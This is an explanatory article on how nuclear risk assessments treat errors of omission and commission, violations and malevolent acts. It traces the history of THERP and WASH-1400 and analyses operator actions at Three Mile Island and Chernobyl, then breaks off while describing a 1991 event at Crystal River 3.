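# Errors of Commission, Violations and Deliberate Acts in Reliability Analysis

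## What are omissions, commissions, violations and malevolent acts?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of safety engineering that identifies the ways people can cause an accident or fail to stop one, and estimates how likely each is. Engineers developed it mainly for nuclear power plants, where it supplies the estimates of human error for a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA combines the frequencies of starting events with the probabilities of later failures to estimate how often accidents happen. European analysts usually call it a probabilistic safety assessment.

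Reliability analysts have long had methods for estimating how often operators skip a step. They have had much less to offer on harmful actions that no procedure calls for. These can happen because an operator hits the wrong switch, the crew misreads the situation, someone breaks a rule to save time, or someone wants to cause damage.

### How a risk assessment counts human failures

A PRA begins with an initiating event, a disturbance such as a pipe break or a loss of outside power that the plant's systems and staff must deal with. For each one, the analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a system might work or fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses a parachute jump as the example in its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013). The jump is the initiating event. If the main chute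 opens, the jumper floats to the ground. If it fails, the jumper survives only if the reserve chute opens. A fault tree starts from one failure, such as that of the reserve chute, and traces it back to causes such as a broken rip cord or a dead battery.

In a reactor study, the paths that matter most end in core damage, which is fuel damage severe enough that the radioactive material it could release might harm the public. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along a path, then adds the resulting frequencies for all paths that end in core damage. The total is the core damage frequency, usually given per reactor-year.

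These trees include human failures alongside failures of pumps and valves. A human failure event is the loss of a plant function because of something people did or failed to do. The particular act or omission that causes it is called an unsafe action, and different unsafe actions can cause the same event. For example, "the reactor gets no emergency water" is a human failure event if people caused it, and the unsafe action could be forgetting to start the pumps or switching them off.

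Each human failure event needs a number, the human error probability. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the manual for a method known as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), give it as a simple ratio:

human error probability = number of errors of a given kind ÷ number of opportunities for that error

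If technicians left a certain valve in the wrong position after 3 tests in 1,000, the probability of that error would be 0.003. Such counts were scarce in 1980, so Swain and Guttmann extrapolated most of the handbook's values from loosely related tasks or relied on their own judgment. They therefore give a range with most estimates. An entry of 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02) means that they saw only about a 10% chance of the true value lying outside the range. They also warn against multiplying the probabilities of human errors as if the errors were independent. A technician might have a 0.05 chance of miscalibrating each of two gauges taken alone, but a 0.20 chance of miscalibrating the second after miscalibrating the first.

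The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) puts most probabilities of failure after an initiating event between 0.1 and 0.0001. The NRC accepts 0.5 or even 1.0 when the situation is likely to confuse the crew, they have rarely trained for it, and only an aggressive crew would work it out in time.

### Before, causing and after the initiating event

Analysts sort human actions by when they happen. He, Andersson and colleagues (2018), in *Errors of Commission in HRA*, a project for Nordic plant operators and the Swedish regulator, use the three categories of the International Atomic Energy Agency:

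- Category A actions come before the event and leave equipment unavailable for the day the plant needs it.
- Category B actions cause the initiating event, alone or together with an equipment failure.
- Category C actions come after the event, while staff are responding to it.

Category A and Category C errors can both affect safety injection, the emergency pumping of water into a reactor that is losing coolant. A technician who closes an injection valve for a test and leaves it closed has made a Category A error, which has no visible effect until a leak occurs, perhaps months later. An operator who stops the pumps during the leak has made a Category C error. A worker who opens the wrong valve and drains coolant out of the system has made a Category B error, which creates the need for safety injection.

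All three of these people did something rather than leaving something undone, yet risk studies treat them quite differently. As He and colleagues point out, many of the Category A and B actions in plant models are already wrong actions of this kind, such as leaving equipment misaligned after testing or causing a loss of coolant. Analysts usually take the frequency of an initiating event from operating records that pool human and mechanical causes, so the total includes Category B errors, although the NRC acknowledges that most studies do not analyse them separately.

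The gap in modelling errors of commission is in Category C. In 2005 the NRC described explicit modelling of these errors as generally beyond PRA practice. In a 2017 survey of plants and technical organisations by He and colleagues, 17 respondents answered the question about Category C. Four explicitly included both the wrong actions and their effects on the plant. Seven allowed for errors of commission somewhere in their error probabilities, but it was unclear whether they had modelled the effects. Six did not consider errors of commission at all.

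The middle group's practice provides only partial coverage, though it can look complete. THERP gives a probability for picking the wrong switch from a row of similar ones, so an analyst can include the chance that the intended task fails. Analysts typically don't model what operating the wrong switch then does to the plant.

Some invented figures show why leaving out errors of commission could matter. Suppose a leak that calls for safety injection happens once in 100 reactor-years. The pumps fail to start automatically once in 1,000 demands, and the crew then fails to start them by hand one time in 100. The frequency of this path is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million per year. Now suppose that in one leak out of 1,000 the crew wrongly stops running pumps and does not restart them in time. The frequency of this second path is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 per year, which is a hundred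 times higher. The difference arises because a wrong stop disables working pumps, while a failure to start them by hand does harm only if the automatic start has already failed. Real probabilities may be far from these, and a wrong stop may be much rarer than one in 1,000, but a study that leaves out the second path in effect sets its probability to zero.

### Two meanings of "error of commission"

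The phrase "error of commission" has changed its meaning since 1980, which makes older tables and newer guidance awkward to read side by side. Swain and Guttmann list five categories of human error:

1. Error of omission: someone leaves out a task, or one of its steps.
2. Error of commission: someone does the required task or step, but does it wrongly.
3. Extraneous act: someone adds an action that the job did not call for.
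4. Sequential error: someone does the steps in the wrong order.
5. Time error: someone acts too early or too late.

They also regard the last three as errors of commission, and list them separately only because their causes often differ. Any of the five counts as an error only if it harms or could harm the system. Risk analysts therefore ignore harmless extraneous acts, such as an operator scratching their nose.

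The handbook describes errors as ways of getting a task wrong, whereas later PRA usage starts from the state of the plant. In 2005 the NRC defined an error of commission as a human failure event resulting from an overt, unsafe action that changes the plant's configuration and leaves it in a degraded state. Examples are stopping running safety injection pumps, closing valves and blocking automatic start signals. An error of omission is the failure to take a required action, such as starting the auxiliary feedwater pumps. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2000) gives a quicker test, in which an omission preserves the status quo and an important error of commission is recognisable by its consequence.

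The two meanings classify some ordinary errors differently. If an operator who should start safety injection turns the neighbouring switch instead, and that switch has no effect, this is an error of commission in the 1980 sense, because the operator performed the step incorrectly. In the later sense it is an omission, because the water is still not flowing and nothing else has changed. If a crew stops the injection pumps too soon, Swain and Guttmann would classify this as an extraneous act, or as a time error if the procedure called for stopping them later. In the later sense it is the standard example of an error of commission.

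The later usage is not fully consistent either. The NRC allows that an omission may leave the plant "inappropriately changed", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that omissions preserve the status quo. Its 2013 glossary combines the old and new meanings of "error of commission", counting both a required task done incorrectly and an unrequired one that could contribute to a failure. From here on, "error of commission" has the later meaning, an action that makes the plant's condition worse, except in discussions of the handbook's own categories.

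### What someone did, and why

"Commission" describes what an action did to the plant, not why someone took it. To describe the reasons, analysts mostly borrow from the psychologist James Reason. He et al. list his four classes alongside the PRA terms. A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. A mistake is a wrong intention carried out as planned, usually because the person has misunderstood the situation. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice, without a wish to cause harm.

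A malevolent act is one intended to cause harm. The NRC excludes such acts from its definition of human error, and Swain and Guttmann had already left them out of their handbook because they were writing about people who mean to do the right thing. It is less clear whether violations count as human error. The handbook's class of "intentional errors", in which an operator believes a wrong act is correct or better than the prescribed one, includes some plain rule-breaking. One example is staff who loosen equipment settings because management has punished them for shutting the reactor down unnecessarily.

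Suppose, then, that a reactor is losing coolant and needs safety injection. The table has five ways of losing it.

| What happens | Effect on the plant | Reason for the act | Swain and Guttmann's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automatic start fails, and the operator who should start the pumps by hand forgets the step | Omission | Lapse | Omission |
| An operator means to stop another pump and turns the switch of a running injection pump | Commission | Slip | Commission |
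| The crew believes the reactor has enough water and stops the pumps | Commission | Mistake | Extraneous act or time error |
| Before the leak, staff bypass the automatic start signal because false starts are a nuisance | Commission (Category A) | Violation | Intentional error |
| Before the leak, someone bypasses the same signal in order to cause damage | Commission (Category A) | Malevolent act | Outside the handbook |

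The table shows only one of several ways to pair effects with reasons. A crew that believes the reactor is full might instead decide not to start idle pumps, which would be an omission caused by a mistake.

The reason for an action matters to the calculation because it affects recovery, the chance that someone notices and corrects the failure before it does damage. The operator who turned the wrong switch wanted the water to keep flowing, so a falling flow reading surprises them and prompts them to act. The crew that stopped the pumps on purpose expects the flow to fall and takes the same reading as confirmation that the action worked. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend that studies concentrate on commissions that come from mistakes, since people who misunderstand the situation are less likely to correct them.

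The last two rows describe the same bypass, and a fault tree would show the same loss of the automatic start. The bypass alone does not stop the crew from starting the pumps by hand. Staff who bypassed the signal for convenience have no reason to prevent a manual start and good reason to help once a leak begins, but a saboteur may have disabled the manual start as well. An analyst who gave both rows the same recovery probability would be assuming that the saboteur disabled only the automatic start.

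## Why did early human reliability methods count omissions and leave out the rest?

The methods that set these boundaries came out of weapons work. Alan Swain presented the first version of THERP at a Human Factors Society symposium in 1962 (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*). His group then spent the 1960s collecting error data, mainly to support the assembly of American nuclear weapons. Assembly workers repeat a fixed list of steps many times, so an analyst can record how often each step goes wrong.

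Swain and Guttmann applied the approach to reactors in their human error estimates for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants. The THERP handbook followed, as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. In 1987 Swain published a simplified version of THERP called ASEP, after the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program.

Analysts often call these the first generation of methods, and a common distinction is that the first generation dealt with omissions and the second added errors of commission. Boring has objected that the THERP handbook also discusses commission, thinking and context. The objection is fair, because the early methods did cover some kinds of wrong action. But they had no way to search for wrong decisions and no model of how a wrong action affects the plant.

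### The operator as a component

The WASH-1400 analysts gave a pump that must start in an accident a demand probability, the chance that it fails to work when needed. The NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) applies the same idea to people, with one probability per action. A fault tree can then include "operator fails to start the pump" next to "pump fails to start" and use the same arithmetic for both. The estimates didn't need to be very precise because the analysts wanted results accurate to about a factor of ten.

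To estimate the probability that the operator fails, a THERP analyst breaks the job into steps and draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step. The analyst assigns an error probability to each failure branch, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and allows for the chance that someone catches the error.

In an invented example, an operator has a 0.003 chance of skipping the step "start the injection pump" and a 0.001 chance of turning a neighbouring switch instead. A colleague who checks the panel misses either error one time in ten. The probability that the pump stays off is then about (0.003 + 0.001) × 0.1, or 0.0004. This calculation includes the wrong switch only as another way of failing to start the pump, and omits the effect that turning it has on the plant.

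Swain and Guttmann had a decent reason for treating people like equipment. They define an error as an action outside the system's tolerance limits, and they attach no blame to it. In their experience, most errors in a well-organised plant come from the work situation, such as confusing labels or awkward procedures. Managers who view errors as calmly as they view faulty parts are more likely to fix these problems. But the comparison fails for decisions, because an operator, unlike a pump, can wrongly conclude that the reactor has enough water and act on that belief.

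### Which wrong actions the methods covered

The WASH-1400 error table has an entry for turning a key-operated switch instead of an ordinary one, and another for turning a switch that differs in shape or position from the right one. A more general entry covers errors of commission such as misreading a label. A note on the key-switch entry excludes cases where the operator misreads the situation and believes the key switch is the correct choice, so that entry's estimate covered slips but not wrong decisions.

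Many other tables in the handbook give probabilities of commission errors in reading displays, writing down readings, operating controls and changing valves. One covers staff who don't use written procedures or who misuse them. Swain and Guttmann also include, among their intentional errors, an operator who vents slightly radioactive gas from the containment building rather than wait for the automatic systems. Their definition of human reliability is wider still, since it requires people both to perform the necessary actions and to refrain from extra ones that harm the system.

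Early methods treated decisions in much less detail. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) reports that Swain and Guttmann maintained that "the occasional error of decision-making" lay within the uncertainty ranges around their other estimates. Analysts also used time-reliability curves, which give the probability that a crew has not responded after a certain number of minutes. Swain's curve had a median of about four minutes, so half of crews would have responded by then.

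Such a curve treats a failed diagnosis as a late one, which in effect makes misdiagnosis a kind of omission. A crew that responds within two minutes to the wrong problem looks like a success. Dougherty thought this got the psychology backwards, because people in an emergency seldom do nothing. They look for signals, fill the gaps with guesses and act on the result.

### The shortage of data

One explanation for the gap is a lack of data. WASH-1400 admitted that no actuarial database of human error rates in nuclear plants existed, and the NRC's *Human Reliability Study* (1976) noted that WASH-1400 had extrapolated from fields such as aerospace and weapons. The handbook covered only calibration, maintenance and selected control room tasks. Swain and Guttmann had not studied refuelling, plant security or the use of computer displays, among other things.

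The NRC set up a panel under the physicist H. W. Lewis in 1977 to review WASH-1400. It reported in September 1978, six months before the accident at Three Mile Island. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) admitted that none of them was an expert on human factors, and they were surprised that other reviewers had written so little about the subject. They listed five limitations:

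- Many event trees that included human errors lacked relevant data, so the analysts had relied on expert opinion.
- Event trees coped badly with actions that people must take within a certain window of time.
- Staff might make an accident "much worse" in ways that are inherently hard to analyse.
- Staff might make it much better, in ways that are equally hard to analyse.
- The real part that staff play in accidents might therefore be very uncertain.

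Later readers have often met a shorter version of the panel's list. In 2000 the NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis*, the manual for the later method ATHEANA, reduced it to four points. The manual kept the point about neglecting helpful actions, but folded the warning that staff could make matters much worse into a general point about uncertain behaviour. The loss matters because that warning described errors of commission without using the term. Half a year after the panel wrote it, the crew at Three Mile Island cut back safety injection while the reactor was losing coolant.

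The panel, however, thought that WASH-1400 had quite likely underrated how much operators help. Its main example was the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which a worker started by accident. The staff improvised ways to keep the reactor cool, and the panel credited them with saving it. The panel also suspected that some event trees missed important human errors, but it saw no easy way to weigh the two effects against each other.

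A shortage of data can't explain why wrong decisions in particular were left out, because data on omissions in accidents were also scarce and the analysts estimated their probabilities anyway. WASH-1400 gives a probability of 0.1 that an operator fails to act correctly after the first 30 minutes of extreme stress, a figure nobody had measured by watching reactor accidents. For harmful extra actions, Swain and Guttmann wrote that often the best they could do was to give a very broad range. Even a very broad range is more informative than leaving the action out, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

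Data are still short because serious accidents are rare, and Boring points out that analysts still have to supplement the data with expert judgement. About forty years after the handbook, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra of the NRC staff were drafting another compilation, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data*. The shortage is still a good reason to use wide uncertainty ranges, but a poor reason to leave an action out of a model.

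### What a wrong action does to the accident

An omission is easy to place in an event tree. If nobody starts the pumps, the plant is in the same state as when the pumps fail to start, which the analyst has already included. A wrong action may put the plant in a state that isn't in the tree. For example, if an operator opens a relief valve during a small leak, the reactor loses coolant by two routes, the pressure falls faster, the instruments show a different pattern, and the crew has less time to respond. Analysts have to work out the physics of each such accident before they can estimate how much it adds to the risk.

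Lewis and colleagues thought that trees realistic enough to include human errors properly needed a great deal of detail, and that the ways staff put equipment out of action were sometimes hard to include. They also said they knew of no specific way WASH-1400 could have done better.

This explanation is convincing for the relief valve but much less so for the standard example, in which the crew stops the injection pumps. That leaves the reactor without injection, and every study of a leak already has a branch for that. The analyst needs only modest extra work to reconsider when the flow stopped and whether the crew would restart it. Computing power in the 1970s may have been an obstacle for more unusual cases, but it didn't keep this one out.

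Leaving out commissions also hid how a single mistaken belief can undermine redundancy, the practice of installing several systems that can do the same job. Lewis and colleagues describe an accident that needs three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the probability of all three is one in a million. That calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and a crew's mistake can make them dependent. If the operators think the reactor is full, they have the same reason to stop every injection pump. The panel listed human error, with fires and earthquakes, among the causes that can defeat several systems at once. A study that gives each pump its own small probability of a wrong stop, and multiplies them together, would almost entirely miss this dependence.

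The objection was never strong where a wrong action only removes a function that the model already includes, but it still has force where the action creates a new kind of accident, and each such case takes analysts time.

### The endless list of possible actions

In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann wrote that people may fail to do what they should, do it incorrectly, or do something extra that harms the system. They called the last of these "the weak link in human reliability analysis" because nobody can anticipate every undesirable extra action. A procedure with 40 steps gives an analyst 40 possible omissions to consider, but an operator could turn any of the hundreds of switches in a control room at any moment.

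They advised analysts to pick out the extra actions with the greatest potential to do damage, but most analysts did less than that. Twenty years later, the ATHEANA manual says that the human failures in risk studies are often missed steps in a procedure. It also thanks managers for backing an attempt to predict errors of commission "when conventional wisdom said it could not be done."

The difficulty of listing every wrong decision also doesn't justify leaving them out, since every event tree is incomplete. Lewis and colleagues wrote that completeness in the mathematical sense is impossible, and that analysts should instead show, with reasonable assurance, that the contribution of whatever they left out is small. Leaving out wrong decisions because they are hard to list doesn't show that their contribution is small.

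The list looks endless partly because the component model treats wrong actions as if they had no cause. Lewis and colleagues had found a similar mistake in WASH-1400's treatment of equipment. At Browns Ferry the last four working relief valves failed after five and a half hours because the crew had opened them repeatedly and used up the compressed air in their shared tank. The WASH-1400 analysts treated the failure as a chance event with a mean time to failure of five and a half hours, which gave a 63% probability that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues compared this with a car that has gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol. The same formula gives the car about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

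Dougherty, a reliability analyst at the contractor Science Applications International, applied much the same reasoning to people in 1993. A wrong decision also has causes, and he looked for them in the context, which includes instrument readings, available time, procedures, and competing goals. Because reactor crews follow detailed emergency procedures, serious wrong decisions should tend to occur where those procedures require a decision, and the number of such places is limited.

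Dougherty's worked example is an emergency measure called feed and bleed. Many reactors remove heat through steam generators, which need a supply of water. If that supply fails completely, the crew can open valves on the reactor itself, let hot coolant escape, and pump fresh water in. This protects the core but contaminates the containment building and means a long shutdown. Dougherty set out the crew's goals, followed the procedures step by step, and found only four general opportunities for a wrong decision. For example, a crew might spend too long on one way of restoring the normal supply, or put off feed and bleed because they expect a repair to succeed any minute.

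Dougherty contrasted this with a risk study of the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, whose analysts had attributed most of the failure probability for feed and bleed to misdiagnosis. He found that hard to believe, because with so many alarms no crew would overlook the loss of all cooling. The crew could instead go wrong in deciding whether to use feed and bleed, which operators badly want to avoid. The two explanations call for different remedies, since clearer alarms would help with misdiagnosis but not with reluctance.

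Context also undermines the claim that decision errors fit inside the handbook's uncertainty ranges. One entry is 0.01, with a range of 0.002 to 0.02. If, again with invented numbers, one accident in 20 gives the crew misleading signals and half of all crews then make the wrong decision, these cases alone contribute 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is above the top of the range. The probability of error in the misleading accidents is 0.5, so an average over all accidents doesn't show which ones need attention.

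Dougherty's argument has two weaknesses. He offered no probabilities, and said it was too early to specify a full method. His short list also assumes that the crew is trying to follow the procedures and that the instruments work. He set instrument failures aside, arguing that they make an already rare accident rarer still. The developers of ATHEANA took almost the opposite view, that serious errors come from unusual plant conditions. If they are right, an analyst has to search through many more situations than Dougherty did.

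No one can list every wrong action, but Dougherty's example is good evidence that analysts can search for the dangerous ones, at least when trained crews are working from written procedures. Maintenance staff and others who work with less guidance are a harder case.

### The assumption that staff mean well

Swain and Guttmann excluded hostile acts in a few lines because their subject was the errors of well-meaning staff. They wrote that malevolent behaviour "is deliberate behavior calculated to produce a harmful effect", so it isn't error. They also described the exclusion as a convention.

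Early methods left out other errors without assuming that staff are obedient. Swain and Guttmann warn that analysts who expect people always to follow instructions will produce estimates that are too optimistic. Dougherty likewise separates saboteurs from rule-breakers by their goals rather than their obedience.

The exclusion is reasonable as a definition and is still in use. It gives no information about how often hostile acts happen, so a core damage frequency that leaves them out covers only accidents. Lewis and colleagues listed acts of violence with fires and earthquakes as common causes, and thought the main protection was to prevent or cope with the initiating events.

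The way error rates are calculated gives a better reason for excluding deliberate damage than the one in the handbook. Dividing past errors by past opportunities helps with prediction only if the next opportunity resembles the earlier ones. An operator who sometimes turns the wrong switch does so whether or not the reactor needs that pump at the time. Someone who wants to cause damage can wait until the pump is needed, and can disable the backup first. An analyst could learn very little from a thousand uneventful tests about what that person will do.

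## What did operators do at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and other reactors?

Reactor accidents soon provided examples of the wrong decisions that the early methods left out. In 1979 the crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cut back safety injection because they thought the reactor had too much water. In 1986 the staff at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine switched off several protections to finish a test. *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis* (Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues, 1995) lists both accidents with three American events from 1992 to 1994 and concludes that errors of commission started or complicated all five. The investigators' accounts mostly support this, although the Chernobyl investigators later withdrew much of the original list of errors.

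### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The Three Mile Island accident began with a blocked pipe, according to the log in the NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective*, an appendix to the ATHEANA manual. Operators had spent about 11 hours trying to clear the pipe, which was part of the system that purifies feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor through the steam generators. They tried to blow it out with compressed air, using the supply that works the plant's valves because it was nearby. Moisture got into that supply, valves in the purification system closed, and the plant lost its main feedwater. The turbine stopped just after 04:00, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds later.

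Backup feedwater pumps started as designed, but the valves in their lines were closed. Maintenance workers had probably left them closed 42 hours earlier, though they had reported reopening them. Tags on the control panel hid the valve indicators, so the crew took eight minutes to find the problem. Meanwhile, pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The relief valve then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose coolant.

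The relief valve's indicator depended on the electrical command, not the valve's position, so the panel indicated a closed valve once the command to close had gone out. The pipe downstream was hot, which would normally suggest escaping steam, but the crew discounted the reading because the valve had a history of leaking.

The relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that the crew uses to control the reactor's pressure. The water sits in the lower part, with the steam above it. In most small leaks the water level in this tank falls, and operators had learned to recognise a leak that way. But when the leak is through the top of the tank, water from the rest of the system moves up towards the opening and steam forming in the reactor pushes more water up, so the level rises while the reactor is losing water.

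As the pressure fell, safety injection started automatically. At 04:05 the pressurizer level was 363 inches and rising toward the procedures' limit of 400. The operators throttled the injection. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that they had cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

The crew feared "going solid", which means filling the whole system with water until no steam bubble is left. Water hardly compresses, so in a solid system a small rise in temperature can raise the pressure steeply and perhaps break something. The operators had learned in the Navy's nuclear programme to regard this as about the worst condition a plant could be in, and their training at Three Mile Island hadn't changed that. At 04:05 the water level was close to its limit, and the panel indicated that the relief valve was closed. Falling pressure was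 the main evidence against their view that the system was too full.

Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* goes further and treats the throttling as the trained response to a rising level. The 400-inch limit supports this, but a limit on the level isn't an instruction to cut injection almost to nothing while the pressure is dropping. The crew had a strong trained preference, and the NRC analysts found that the procedures gave no direct guidance for a leak through this valve.

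Another crew had already done much the same in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant from the same manufacturer, and the pressurizer level rose. According to BTW Media, the operators interrupted safety injection, then closed a second valve in the line, and the event ended without core damage. The two crews' similar reactions are decent evidence that the situation mattered more than the individuals.

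At Three Mile Island the crew took more than two hours to close the second valve. The log includes several chances to find the leak:

- **04:14 to 04:20.** A safety disc burst on the tank that collects the relief valve's discharge. The operators noticed the tank's pressure drop but did not connect it with a leak.
- **04:38.** Pumps were running to remove water from the floor of the containment building. The operators turned them off.
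- **05:14 and 05:41.** The main coolant pumps vibrated heavily because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The operators shut them down to protect them, which ended the forced flow through the core.
- **06:18 to 06:22.** The operators asked for the temperature of the discharge line again and closed the second valve.

By then the damage had begun. The water fell as low as about three feet above the bottom of the fuel, and parts of the fuel passed 2,500°F (about 1,370°C). Thermometers at the top of the core read so high that the crew thought they were faulty.

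The NRC appendix contains conflicting accounts of when the operators restored injection. According to its summary, they made no attempt until 08:17, more than four hours after the throttling. Its log shows them starting safety injection by hand at 07:20, when one pump came on. It also shows that pump and another tripping at about 08:17, and the crew starting pumps again over the next ten minutes. A pump can't trip unless it is running, so the first attempt must have come before 08:17. The crew most likely restored some flow at 07:20, about three and a quarter hours after the throttling, and had to restart it an hour later.

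The President's Commission concluded that the stuck valve would not have damaged the core if the crew had not throttled the injection. Few accidents are such clear examples of an error of commission. The automatic system had worked, and the crew overrode it because they had understandably misread the plant's condition.

### Chernobyl, 26 April 1986

The staff at Chernobyl's Unit 4 wanted to test whether a turbine could supply emergency power. If the plant lost outside electricity, its diesel generators would need time to start. Engineers hoped that a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could run the pumps for 40 to 50 seconds. The test was planned for 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, roughly a fifth to a third of full power.

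The grid dispatcher asked the plant to stay at half power for about nine hours, which pushed the test into the night. When the operators resumed the reduction, the power collapsed to 30 megawatts, and they could only bring it back to 200. To reach even that level, they had to pull almost all the control rods out of the core, because xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, had built up and was holding the power down. They started the test at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor.

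Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in August 1986. Their working document, which the IAEA distributed, listed the six most dangerous violations by the staff and named an extremely improbable combination of violations as the prime cause. The designers had provided no protection against this combination because they had thought it impossible. The agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, found the account plausible and based its own report on it. That report, the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, described a "series of wilful violations of procedure".

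In 1992 the group revised its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7). By then a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg had compared what the staff did with the rules in force at the plant. The table lists the 1986 allegations beside the 1992 findings.

| Allegation in 1986 | Finding in 1992 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The staff left too few control rods in the core | They broke this rule, but probably didn't know the figure at the critical time and didn't know that it affected emergency shutdown | Kept, with much of the blame moved to design and missing information |
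| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade this, though one should have | Withdrawn |
| An operator caused the collapse to 30 megawatts by mishandling the controls | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have malfunctioned | Withdrawn as a proven error |
| They ran all eight main pumps, with too much flow | The rules allowed eight pumps, but the flow through some of them was above the limit | Partly kept |
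| They blocked the automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines | The rules required this at low power | Withdrawn |
| They blocked the shutdown signals for water level and steam pressure in the steam drums | The rules allowed the pressure change. The staff failed to reset the water-level trip, but a second trip at a lower level still worked | Mostly withdrawn |
| They disconnected the emergency core cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident. Shteynberg's commission still found a breach of another rule | Withdrawn by INSAG, kept by the commission |
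| They went ahead with the test in the wrong conditions | They changed the test on the spot, at a power far below the plan | Kept, as the most serious criticism |

The first row, on the reserve of control rods in the core, matters most. Operators measured this reserve as a number of equivalent rods, and the rules called for shutdown at 15. Soviet experts calculated that it was 6 to 8 just before the test. In 1986 the IAEA group described a computer printout of the rod positions as a clear warning that the operator had ignored. By 1992 the group thought he probably did not know the value. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, stood about 50 metres from the control desk, and had become unreliable that night.

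The staff also misunderstood the reason for the rule. They thought the reserve was there to help them keep the power even across a very large core, but it also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, and when the rod was fully raised there was water beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when a fully raised rod started down and its graphite pushed that water out, the power in the lower part of the core rose before it fell. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

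Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this effect in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants with such reactors that he would limit the number of fully raised rods, but no limit followed. Steam made the problem worse because, in this type of reactor at low power, more steam in the core increased the power, which in turn produced more steam. The IAEA group concluded in 1992 that lowering the rods was probably a decisive step in the accident.

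This changes how the blocked turbine trip should be judged. In 1986 the group wrote that the trip "would have saved the reactor". But it would have dropped the same rods into the same core, and by 1992 the group thought it might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. Nuclear Engineering International estimates that blocking the trip probably delayed the accident by 39 seconds. The group also said in 1986 that the operator should have shut down the reactor on seeing the printout, which is probably wrong for the same reason.

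Pressing the shutdown button is also an awkward case for the definition of an error of commission. Read literally, the definition covers it, because it was an action and probably made the plant's condition much worse. Yet the operator did what any operator should do with a reactor in trouble. A test based only on consequences can classify a correct response as an error if the reactor's design makes that response dangerous.

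Shteynberg's commission added that the reactor could have reached a similar state without anyone breaking a rule. If an automatic system had cut the power while the reactor was running at full power with a permitted reserve of 26 rods, the reserve could have fallen below 15 after about an hour at 200 to 300 megawatts. Any shutdown from there, manual or automatic, could have had the same result.

The advisory group, INSAG, still thought that the staff had badly judged critical actions. It also objected that people at the plant took disabling protection lightly, since the reactor had run at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling disconnected. When the operators couldn't reach 700 megawatts, they changed the test instead of stopping to think. Anatoly Dyatlov, who was the plant's deputy chief engineer and so not a neutral witness, defended the crew in Nuclear Engineering International.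 He wrote that running eight pumps was routine, but accepted that the flow had been too high in some of them. In a later article in the same magazine, he rejected the claim, which INSAG had kept, that the high flow had made water boil at the bottom of the core.

The "extremely improbable combination" of violations deserves as much scepticism as the list of them. The combination would be improbable if the violations had been independent, but the Soviet document gives a motive for each of the six, and four of the motives concern the test: to meet its requirements, to be able to repeat it, to carry on despite instability, and to stop the emergency cooling from starting by accident. Staff who badly want to finish a test have one reason to do all four, much as a crew that thinks the reactor is full has one reason to stop every pump.

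### Bypassed safety systems at American plants

After Chernobyl, the NRC's *Task CH1 Administrative Controls and Operational Practices* called on agency staff to review how American plants controlled practices such as bypassing safety systems. The agency's office for operating data later searched its event reports for cases of bypassing. Hodges (1994), in *Request for Review and Comments*, returned the research division's comments on what seems to be an early draft of that office's review. The finished review, AEOD/E95-01 (1995), counted 14 events in 41 months in which staff inappropriately bypassed or defeated an engineered safety feature, a system, such as safety injection, that starts automatically in an accident.

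With about 110 power reactors in the country, that is roughly one event per 27 reactor-years, or one somewhere in the United States about every three months.

On 8 December 1991, the Crystal River 3 plant in Florida was starting up after a short maintenance outage and was at about 10% power. In the pressurizer, a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam when the pressure gets too high. At 02:49 the spray valve opened to correct a small rise in pressure, and its actuator failed, leaving the valve partly open. The panel showed the valve as closed, but the spray continued and the pressure fell.

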